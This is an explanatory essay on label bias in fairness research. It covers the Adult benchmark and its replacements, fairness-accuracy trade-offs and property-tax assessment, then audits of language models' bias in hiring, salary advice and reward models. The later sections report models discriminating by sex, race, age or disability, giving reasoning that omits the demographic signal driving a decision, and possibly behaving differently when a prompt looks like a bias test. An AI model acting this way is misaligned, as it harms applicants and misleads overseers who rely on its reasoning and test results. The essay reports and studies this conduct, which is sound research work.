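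In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted labels to see how the error changes with the amount of bias. They used 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines, and shrank the outlines for some of the women but none of the men. The table gives the gaps in overlap between groups, in percentage points, for all three studies.

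| Test | Gap on clean labels | Gap on corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, by age | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Neck scans, by age | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Faces, half of the women's outlines shrunk | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Faces, three quarters of the women's outlines shrunk | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Faces, half of the women's outlines enlarged | 1.7 | 8.3 |

When the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters, the true gap tripled but the measured gap fell slightly. A likely reason is that with half the outlines shrunk, the model cannot match both the shrunken and the full-size outlines, so it scores badly on many of the women's photographs. With three quarters shrunk, it learns to draw women's outlines too small, and its outlines match the test labels, as the copying model's predictions do in the hiring example. A team that saw only the corrupted labels would think the model had become fairer.

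Parikh and colleagues also looked for suspect labels without using clean ones, by finding places where a model's confident predictions differed from the outline it was given. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3% with no corruption to 15% when half of their outlines were shrunk, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. But the signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were shrunk, because the model had learned to reproduce the error.

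## Benchmark datasets built from unequal records

Legast and colleagues could score models on both fair and biased labels because they had added the bias themselves. Most researchers who test a fairness method take a public dataset and treat its labels as correct. Very often that dataset is *Adult*, a UCI file of records on 48,842 people, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year.

### The pay gap as the correct answer

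The file's documentation gives its source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households that the government uses to estimate unemployment. They rebuilt a slightly larger version of the file, with 49,531 people, that includes each person's actual income, whereas *Adult* shows only whether it was above $50,000.

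The earliest known fairness paper to use *Adult* dates from 2009. The dataset was chosen partly because it records sensitive attributes such as sex and race. Two popular toolkits for fairness research, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, later included it as a standard example. By 2021, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it.

In 1994, about 24% of the whole population earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model scores well by reproducing those differences. Suppose a man and a woman have the same education, occupation and working hours, but he earned $52,000 and she earned $46,000. A model that predicts an income above $50,000 for both is wrong about her, while one that has learned to lower its estimate for women is right about both. If the survey recorded both incomes correctly and the label stands only for income, this is historical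 bias and not label bias.

Models also look unusually accurate for lower-earning groups because so many of their members have low incomes. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression classifies 85% of people correctly overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. But predicting a low income for every woman would be correct about 89% of the time. Someone who compared only accuracy might conclude that the model works best for women.

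### What happens when the threshold moves

With the actual incomes, Ding and colleagues could relabel the data using thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. For each threshold, they trained a model that combines many decision trees, then used three methods for achieving demographic parity. One changed the data before training, another changed the training, and the third applied a different cut-off to each group after training.

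The results depended heavily on the threshold. Parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income of $26,000, than near $50,000. This is probably because a model predicts high incomes for few people in any group at $50,000, so equalising the rates means changing fewer predictions. With the method that changed training, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, too few people had high incomes to compare the methods' true positive rates reliably. The accuracy loss reported for parity on *Adult* therefore depends partly on the round-number threshold that the dataset's creators chose.

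Ding and colleagues released replacements for *Adult* through a software package called folktables, which offers five prediction tasks. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The task closest to *Adult* is ACSIncome, with 1.66 million people in the 2018 data. It keeps the $50,000 income threshold by default, though researchers can choose others.

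Results on the new data varied so much between states that a single result could establish little. Setting separate cut-offs to achieve parity reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model that achieved parity in one state could fail to achieve it in another. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their gaps between groups hardly changed.

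The inequality persisted in newer data. In the 1994 data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. In the 2018 data the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the $50,000 threshold for high earners was worth much less in 2018, so the label covers a different part of the income scale. ACSIncome is newer and larger than *Adult*, but it still treats what people were paid as the correct answer.

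### Why researchers still use Adult

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found *Adult* in 48 studies and listed it among the field's most common datasets. Some of those studies are older, but new papers still test their ideas on *Adult*, including *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). In September 2026, Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* still described *Adult*, COMPAS and German Credit (a small file of loan applicants) as the usual test cases.

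Researchers are fairly open about why they use these datasets. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* explains that its datasets are well established, need no further cleaning and appear in many earlier studies. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) uses standard datasets "for benchmarking purposes only", because most existing fairness methods already have code for them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges that *Adult*, COMPAS and German Credit have problems, but includes them because they are the field's de facto benchmark. It also reports experiments on the replacements for *Adult*.

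Researchers find it hard to stop using *Adult* because they need comparable results. Someone with a new method has to show that it beats the old ones, which already have published scores on *Adult*. On a new dataset, the researcher would have to get each old method running, tune it, and persuade readers that the tuning was fair. Using *Adult* takes less work, and every paper that does so adds another score for the next one to match. A researcher who stops using it while others continue can no longer compare a new method with their published scores.

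Some researchers are trying to widen the choice of datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) introduced FairGround, a collection of datasets for fairness research. Narla used folktables in place of *Adult* and loaded the data for three of eight evaluations through FairGround. Two of those three datasets turned out to be the same law school file, because the usual source for one of them was unavailable. Narla then corrected several models on each dataset by using separate cut-offs for each group. This reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been large but increased it in 3 of the 4 where there had been almost none, a pattern that a study of *Adult* alone could not have found.

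### The claim that fairness costs accuracy

Papers that use these benchmarks commonly report that fairer models are less accurate. One reason to expect this is that ordinary training searches for the most accurate model available, and a fairness requirement rules some models out. The most accurate model that remains may match the most accurate one overall but cannot beat it.

This is correct for a fixed set of models and a fixed set of labels, but a mediocre model may still be able to become both fairer and more accurate. Even on the old benchmarks, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* found that raising accuracy reduced total unfairness, while existing fairness methods moved unfairness from one measure to another.

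The more basic objection is to the labels. In the hiring example, the correct model appeared 7.5 points less accurate than the copying model because both were scored against the managers' decisions. Researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build a fairness method, then score the method as though the labels were right. Wick, Panda and Tristan's 2019 paper *Unlocking Fairness* called this inconsistency a "modeling-evaluating dualism".

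Wick and colleagues tested the objection with simulated data, where they knew both the true labels and the corrupted ones. They assumed that true labels were equally favourable in both groups, then corrupted some of them against one group. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate when scored on the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary model when scored on the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of corruption. The researchers found the same pattern in COMPAS data after treating the arrest records as correct, selecting test cases so that both groups had equal rates, and adding bias of their own.

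One of their methods also used people without labels. It added a penalty to training,

(average predicted probability in group A − average predicted probability in group B)²

and calculated it over a large unlabelled sample. This helped when the training data had selection bias as well as label bias. The other two fairness methods equalised the groups in the lopsided training data, and so overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. The unlabelled sample represented the population, so the penalty based on it kept the acceptance rates almost equal.

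These results depend on the assumption that the groups are equally qualified. Wick and colleagues dropped that assumption in another test, which kept the original difference in rearrest rates in the COMPAS records. Fairness reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they had added enough label bias. They concede that their argument can look circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then reward fair models. They reply that random predictions are also fair, so fairness alone does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. According to NeurIPS's summary of its reviews, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers valued the idea but found the experiments weak.

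Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that "accuracy" in such research often means only agreement with recorded labels. Their example is redlining, in which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants. If the lenders' files mark those applicants as likely defaulters, a model that approves them is scored as less accurate. Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that only fairness needs justifying, when one could equally speak of the "cost of accuracy". They are right that the wording is a choice, but if the labels are sound, changing it would not remove a measured loss of accuracy.

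### Real exam results and biased predictions

Simulations provide limited evidence because the researcher decides how the prejudice works. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, points out that many simulations flip labels at random within a group, whereas real prejudice also depends on a person's other characteristics. Developers may also build the same assumptions into the simulated data and the method they test on it, making the method perform unrealistically well.

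Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, describe an alternative that uses real students and real human predictions. They started from an existing dataset about high school students, with details of their studies and free time and whether they passed an exam. They then gave volunteers limited information about each student and asked them to predict the grade. They expected the volunteers to underrate boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazy and immature, and a pilot study confirmed this. The finished dataset contains each student's real exam result and a biased human prediction.

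Lenders and Calders treat the exam result as the fair label because every student had a chance to show what they could do, though the exam may have its own biases. Rejected job applicants never get that chance, so a hiring file cannot supply a second label this way. The volunteers also made ordinary mistakes in their predictions, since they knew little about the students and nobody's future depended on their answers.

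*ABCFair* used this dataset, which covers 856 students, to compare ten fairness methods. It trained models on the human predictions and scored them against both those predictions and the exam results, across five random splits. As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the human predictions but rose when measured against the exam results. The ranking of the methods also reversed, so a developer who had only the biased human predictions would have picked the wrong methods.

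This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one small dataset and one kind of prejudice. *ABCFair* notes that dual-label datasets are rare and often small. They are hard to collect for the decisions that matter most, because a bank, for example, would have to lend to people it wanted to refuse.

### When the trade-off is real

*ABCFair* also tested the methods on the folktables data, which it describes as free of label bias, and there stricter fairness limits did reduce performance. One task is to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, and an unconstrained model was right 78.8% of the time. The strictest test required the rate of favourable predictions for every sex, age and racial group to be within 10% of the overall rate. Only two of the ten methods met it. The one that used separate cut-offs was right 77.5% of the time and the other only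 49.6%, so the choice of method affected accuracy far more than the requirement itself.

The loss of accuracy was similar for income. On the national ACSIncome data, Ding and colleagues used separate cut-offs for white and Black people to reduce the gap between their rates of high-income predictions from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. That is a real loss for someone who needs to know what people earn, but if income is a proxy for ability, part of the 2.5-point drop may occur because the model no longer reproduces unequal pay.

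A trade-off can also arise when every label is right but the features are less informative about one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, analyse this case. They measure how well the features separate qualified from unqualified people with a quantity called Chernoff information. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among unqualified and qualified people, it is

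C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, taking the minimum over u between 0 and 1

A higher value means the best possible classifier makes fewer errors. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the value equals (difference between the averages)² / (8σ²).

Suppose half of each group is qualified and test scores have a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified people average 1 in both groups. Qualified people average 4 in group A but only 3 in group B, perhaps because the test suits them less well. C is then 9/8 for group A and 4/8 for group B.

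| | Cut-off | True positive rate | False positive rate | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, most accurate cut-off | 2.5 | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| Group B, most accurate cut-off | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Group B, lowered to match A's true positive rate | 1.5 | 93% | 31% | 19% |
| Group A, raised to match B's true positive rate | 3.0 | 84% | 2% | 9% |

Either way of equalising the true positive rates causes more errors. Correcting the labels would not help, because they contain no mistakes, but a better test would. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting more features better separates the groups' qualified members from their unqualified ones and eases the trade-off.

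They also prove that any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy on the given data is both fair and as accurate as possible on some "ideal" distributions. In this example, the cut-off of 1.5 would be the best one for group B if its unqualified members averaged 0 instead of 1. The theorem does not show that any of these distributions describes group B, so a developer would still need evidence about what the test gets wrong.

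### Property taxes

US property taxes show that a trade-off can be almost absent in practice. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion. Most assessors have little information about individual homes, so their estimates tend towards the local average. If an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $320,000, a 1% tax becomes regressive, taking 1.2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.8% of the more expensive home's.

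Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, covering 95% of US counties. They treated the sale price as the correct value and excluded foreclosures and sales between people who knew each other. One of their three measures of fairness is the slope β₁ in

log(assessed value / sale price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(sale price)

A negative slope means that owners of cheaper homes pay too large a share. For the two homes above it is about −0.29.

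Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. Smith and colleagues then built models for each county, trained them on older sales and tested them on the latest year. Adding facts about the homes usually improved accuracy, and the gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Adding public census data about neighbourhoods would improve both in hundreds of counties.

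More accurate assessments do not always make a property tax fairer. Correcting the value of an overassessed cheap home makes the tax less regressive, but correcting an underassessed one makes it more regressive. In practice, the estimates erred mainly by clustering too close to the average, which overvalues cheap homes. Better data reduced this error and so made the tax fairer.

Whether a perfectly accurate model is fair also depends on how fairness is defined. If every assessment matched the sale price, the tax would be exactly proportional, so a perfect model would also be perfectly fair. On *Adult*, a perfect model would reproduce the whole pay gap and fail demographic parity. The law bases the tax on market value, so the recorded sale price is close to the intended label, although sale prices may reflect segregation.

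Current assessments could also be much better. Only 16% of the assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical models of the kind that researchers have found more accurate, though the sample was not representative. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a trade-off would appear once assessments became much better. They also cite studies that found trade-offs in criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising.

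## Language models and the tests of their bias

The developers of a language model use the text itself as the label, because text has no separate outcome to check a prediction against, as a sale price lets a tax assessor check an estimate. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a passage (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be part of a word), and training adjusts the model until its probabilities match what people wrote. If 80% of passages that begin "the engineer said that" continue with "he", the model learns a probability of about 0.8 for "he". A program that always chooses the most likely word will then write "he" every time, which amplifies the gap much as a cut-off of 0.5 did in hiring.

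A pretrained model, or base model, continues text but is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further in stages called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The recorded label is now a rater's choice, so the ratings can add a preference that the pretraining text lacked or suppress one that it had.

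### What text records about work

Early evidence of bias came from word vectors, embeddings that place words with similar contexts close together. *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) measured whether the vectors for 50 occupations lay closer to female or to male words. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compared vectors from successive decades of the twentieth century and found that the gender associations of occupations changed along with women's share of them in the census. The text recorded women's share of occupations fairly accurately, and the vectors inherited historical bias from it.

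Online media are much less accurate about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) report that US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. They examined 657,035 pictures from Google searches for 3,495 kinds of people, such as doctors and bankers, and human coders placed the women in younger age groups than the men. The gap also appears where the true ages are known. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones in pictures from the film database IMDb, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. In the sales industry, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the men were older in Google's pictures. They could compare the pictures with the census only by industry, because the census data do not give age by sex for single occupations.

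Text has the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models gave similar results.

Guilbeault and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024, under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The model made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. It then scored résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men slightly more, with each extra year adding about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. Because the model had written different résumés for men and women, the scores reflect content as well as names.

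### Pay and hiring give different answers

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four language models what salary a job applicant should request first in a negotiation. The applicant was seeking a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver in 2024. For each job, the prompts differed only in a phrase such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant". Each model answered every version 30 times.

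The researchers compared pairs of users who differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. In 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), the suggested salaries differed significantly. The share ranged from 21% for GPT-4o Mini to 34% for Mixtral 8x22B. Women often got substantially lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. The team then combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

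A knowledge test would not have revealed this. When Sorokovikova and colleagues told the models to answer exam questions as personas such as a woman or a migrant, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy.

A lower figure for women is bad advice even if it accurately predicts what women ask for or earn, because a woman who follows it opens the negotiation with a smaller demand. She wants to know what she could get, which may differ from the past pay recorded in the text.

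The same models can favor women in hiring decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns, with three separate questions: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get a "yes" on hiring, and they were rated as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and 11 cents at most, in Mistral's offers for consulting. Asking the models to be fair or to explain their answers did not reliably reduce the gaps.

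In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a pay gap of a similar size, also in older models. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, each acting as two kinds of recruiter, estimated higher average salaries for the men in all ten cases, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A further experiment on 300 résumés tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases tested, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. A model given no names could therefore still estimate lower salaries for women if their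 referees or their own résumés described them in terms usually used for women.

### Résumé audits and the reversal

Audits of résumé screening adapt the correspondence experiment that Kline and colleagues ran on employers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan, in which résumé-retrieval systems favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. In a later experiment, 528 people screened résumés with recommendations from simulated models that favoured one race. They followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time, so human review may not remove a model's bias.

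Newer models often lean the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to an interview. Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443:

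(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Kline and colleagues had found the same gap among large employers. The table gives results for five of the models, and a plus sign means the model favoured white or male applicants. In the table, gaps below 0.4 points are not statistically reliable once the researchers allow for the number of models they tested.

| Model | White minus Black, points | Male minus female, points |
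|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white applicants. The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.0 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation includes only GPT-3.5-turbo.

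Other studies have also found bias in favour of women. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all favoured women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, across six models and three tasks. The paper suggests that safety training may overcorrect, and notes that a clean test of this would compare a base model with its post-trained version.

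Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They generated candidates for 177 occupations, stated each candidate's sex, race and disability outright, and estimated how much each fact changed the chance of selection in 29 models. Ten base models had a post-trained counterpart with the same architecture. The table shows how much more or less often each group succeeded than otherwise identical candidates. The figures for employers come from earlier correspondence experiments with different jobs and applicants, so they are only roughly comparable.

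| Group | Human employers | Post-trained models | Change due to post-training in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +4% | +13% | +11% |
| Black candidates | −32% | +9% | +8% |
| Disabled candidates | −41% | −6% | −5% |

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These increases are less dramatic than they sound because the base models chose almost at random and had no strong preferences of any kind, even for better qualifications. Post-training also raised the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to that weight, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half, and the disability penalty shrank. Post-training still seems to have created most of the preference for women and Black candidates, but much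 of the increase came from models learning to do the task.

The difference between the groups may come from the training examples. Olmo 3 is a model whose training data is all public. In the safety part of its fine-tuning examples, disability comes up nearly as often as race or gender, but examples that argue for equal treatment are 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This imbalance fits the pattern, though nobody has retrained the model on more balanced examples to see whether the penalty disappears.

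*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, using pairs of candidates for 76 graduate occupations. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. In Olmo, the shift appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that most improved the model's choice of qualified applicants. The post-trained models also agreed with each other much more. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the agreement to skills and degrees, and most of the inequality between groups to age.

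Some preferences seem to predate post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how expert a model's answers were when the prompt mentioned people from different groups. Fine-tuning generally made the answers more expert but left the ranking of the groups much the same, which suggests that the differences between groups came from pretraining.

### Why the audits disagree

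Some audits still find a preference for men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's audit, by contrast, women's advantage grew with the wage.

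The two studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. Perhaps a model asked to choose between "a man" and "a woman" for a job draws on associations between jobs and sexes, while a model given full profiles can weigh qualifications. The mix of jobs could also matter. The hiring task in *Biases in the Blind Spot* covered only software engineers, so it could not show whether the preference for women varies by occupation.

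Small additions to a prompt can also create a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told every model not to discriminate, which worked when the prompt was short. When they added a company's name and location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2% to 11%. The gaps changed little when the researchers removed the diversity language in the text from Meta's careers page, which they had suspected was the cause.

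The models' written reasoning gave no warning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning about any of them. Karvonen and Marks then looked inside the open models. For each layer they found the direction u that separates activations (the model's internal numbers) for one group from those for the other, and b, the midpoint between the two groups along it. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint:

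v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The method reduced the race and gender gaps to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. This is good evidence that the gaps depended on an internal representation of race or gender, regardless of the model's stated reasoning.

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hiring, lending and medical triage tasks, the models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time. Only names signalled race and gender. When all four applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what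 such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, and called those requests bias tests just as often. The models may therefore have tied applications only because the texts were otherwise the same.

The researchers disguised other ranking requests by giving applicants different qualifications, balanced across groups. In open-ended answers, the models called only 2% of these requests bias tests. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction, in any domain or format. Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5, which was not significant after correction. Their interview rate differed from white applicants' by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an average gap much above half a percentage point. Being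 listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as that of any group.

The result suggests that recent models, on average, show no large racial preference when only a name signals race. Gao and colleagues' finding of a gap of about one point in Qwen3.5 is compatible with this, because averaging five models can hide one model's preference. Vohra and Ravikiran used just 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They did not test age or disability, for which other audits found penalties.

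### What counts as the right answer

All the paired audits assume that a model should treat identical applicants alike. Stereotype benchmarks differ in the standard they use, and some do not state it.

WinoBias and Winogender, both from 2018, test whether a program can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The electrician thanked the librarian because she had found the manual", "she" is the librarian. A program that relies on stereotypes gets this right but may choose the electrician if the pronoun is "he". WinoBias measures the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that don't. It uses US labour statistics to decide which jobs count as male or female, but the meaning of each sentence determines the answer, so a perfect program ignores the statistics. Winogender compares a program's choices with women's actual share of each job, and treats a close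 match as a sign of bias. Caliskan and colleagues had taken a similar match as evidence that word vectors also contained accurate information about the world.

The wording of many requests does not determine a correct answer. Suppose women hold 20% of engineering jobs, and three models each write 100 stories about an engineer.

| | Women among the engineers | Distance from the workforce | Distance from equal shares |
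|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 15 | 45 |

Model 3 is worse than Model 1 on both measures because it exaggerates the imbalance. But Model 1 is perfect on one measure and Model 2 on the other. A film-maker who wants a realistic office might prefer Model 1, and a publisher of careers books for children might prefer Model 2. The standard of ignoring group membership does not help to choose between them, since the request mentions nobody whose sex the model could ignore. That standard applies when someone asks about a particular person, and a model that writes about women only 20% of the time could still rate identical résumés equally. The broader argument about which standard to use does not depend on language models.

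Judging a model by whether it matches the workforce also requires choosing which workforce to use. US labour statistics may be wrong for a user in another country, and they go out of date. Not every stereotype would meet this standard, either. The age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found fails the other standards, and it fails this one too because the census contains no such gap.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology in *Language (Technology) Is Power* (2020). They found that the papers' motivations were often vague, and that many did not explain what harm the bias would do, or to whom. Blodgett and another team then examined the benchmarks WinoBias, Winogender, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). The last two present pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more stereotypical. The team found ambiguities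 and unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is and how a pair of sentences measures it. If the sentences in a pair differ in more than the group they mention, or contain no recognisable stereotype, a model's choice between them is hard to interpret as bias.

An average score can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports StereoSet results for reward models, where a negative score means the model preferred the stereotype. Skywork-8B scored −0.04 overall, which looks nearly neutral, but it scored −0.56 for gender, −0.32 for profession, +0.29 for race and +0.42 for religion. Developers' summaries can be too brief to reveal such differences. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in a set of safety evaluations that includes bias, but readers cannot tell from that comparison alone which groups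 of people the bias tests covered or what standard they used.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Angelina Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that many tests reward models for ignoring groups even where groups differ in a way that matters. For example, US law makes men but not women liable for a military draft, so a model that gives both sexes the same answer about it is wrong. They wrote 16,000 questions on eight topics and tested ten models. Some questions are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as the law. Others are normative, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. A separate category covers mere associations between groups and traits.

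They found that awareness of differences is a separate ability from the fairness that other tests measure, and that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at it. The second finding is plausible if those methods mainly teach a model to give every group the same answer. Anyone can check the answers to factual questions, such as who is liable for the draft. Scores on the normative questions deserve less trust because they partly measure whether a model shares the question writers' values.

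*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for the wrong answers. Models may have learned about the difference but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. In the study, across four benchmarks and ten models, models did significantly better when they had to identify any relevant difference between the groups before deciding than when they had to decide at once. The improvement suggests that the models already contained much of the knowledge. It also means that a one-step benchmark can understate what a model has learned about a group.

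### What raters pass on through reward models

A reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual method, training fits the scores to the raters' choices with

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either, and if one leads by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring it. If raters tend to prefer answers that contain a stereotype, those answers get higher scores, and the language model learns to produce more of them. The formula has no term for why a rater preferred an answer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that the makers of most preference datasets document their raters poorly, so outsiders also know little about the raters.

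*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested 16 reward models; 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none preferred the reverse. On race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred sentences that contradicted them. Those last seven ranked highest among the models scored on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Raters or developers may have paid more attention to race than to gender, which would fit the uneven treatment of groups in Olmo's training examples. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models can systematically favour harmful stereotypes, and that they match the opinions of some demographic groups poorly. Telling a reward model which group's views to adopt was not enough to correct this.

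A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and some of its preferences come from that model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured different values from those built on Gemma, even when the researchers trained both on the same preference data. The study concerns values in general, so it does not establish that reward models inherit preferences between demographic groups in the same way.

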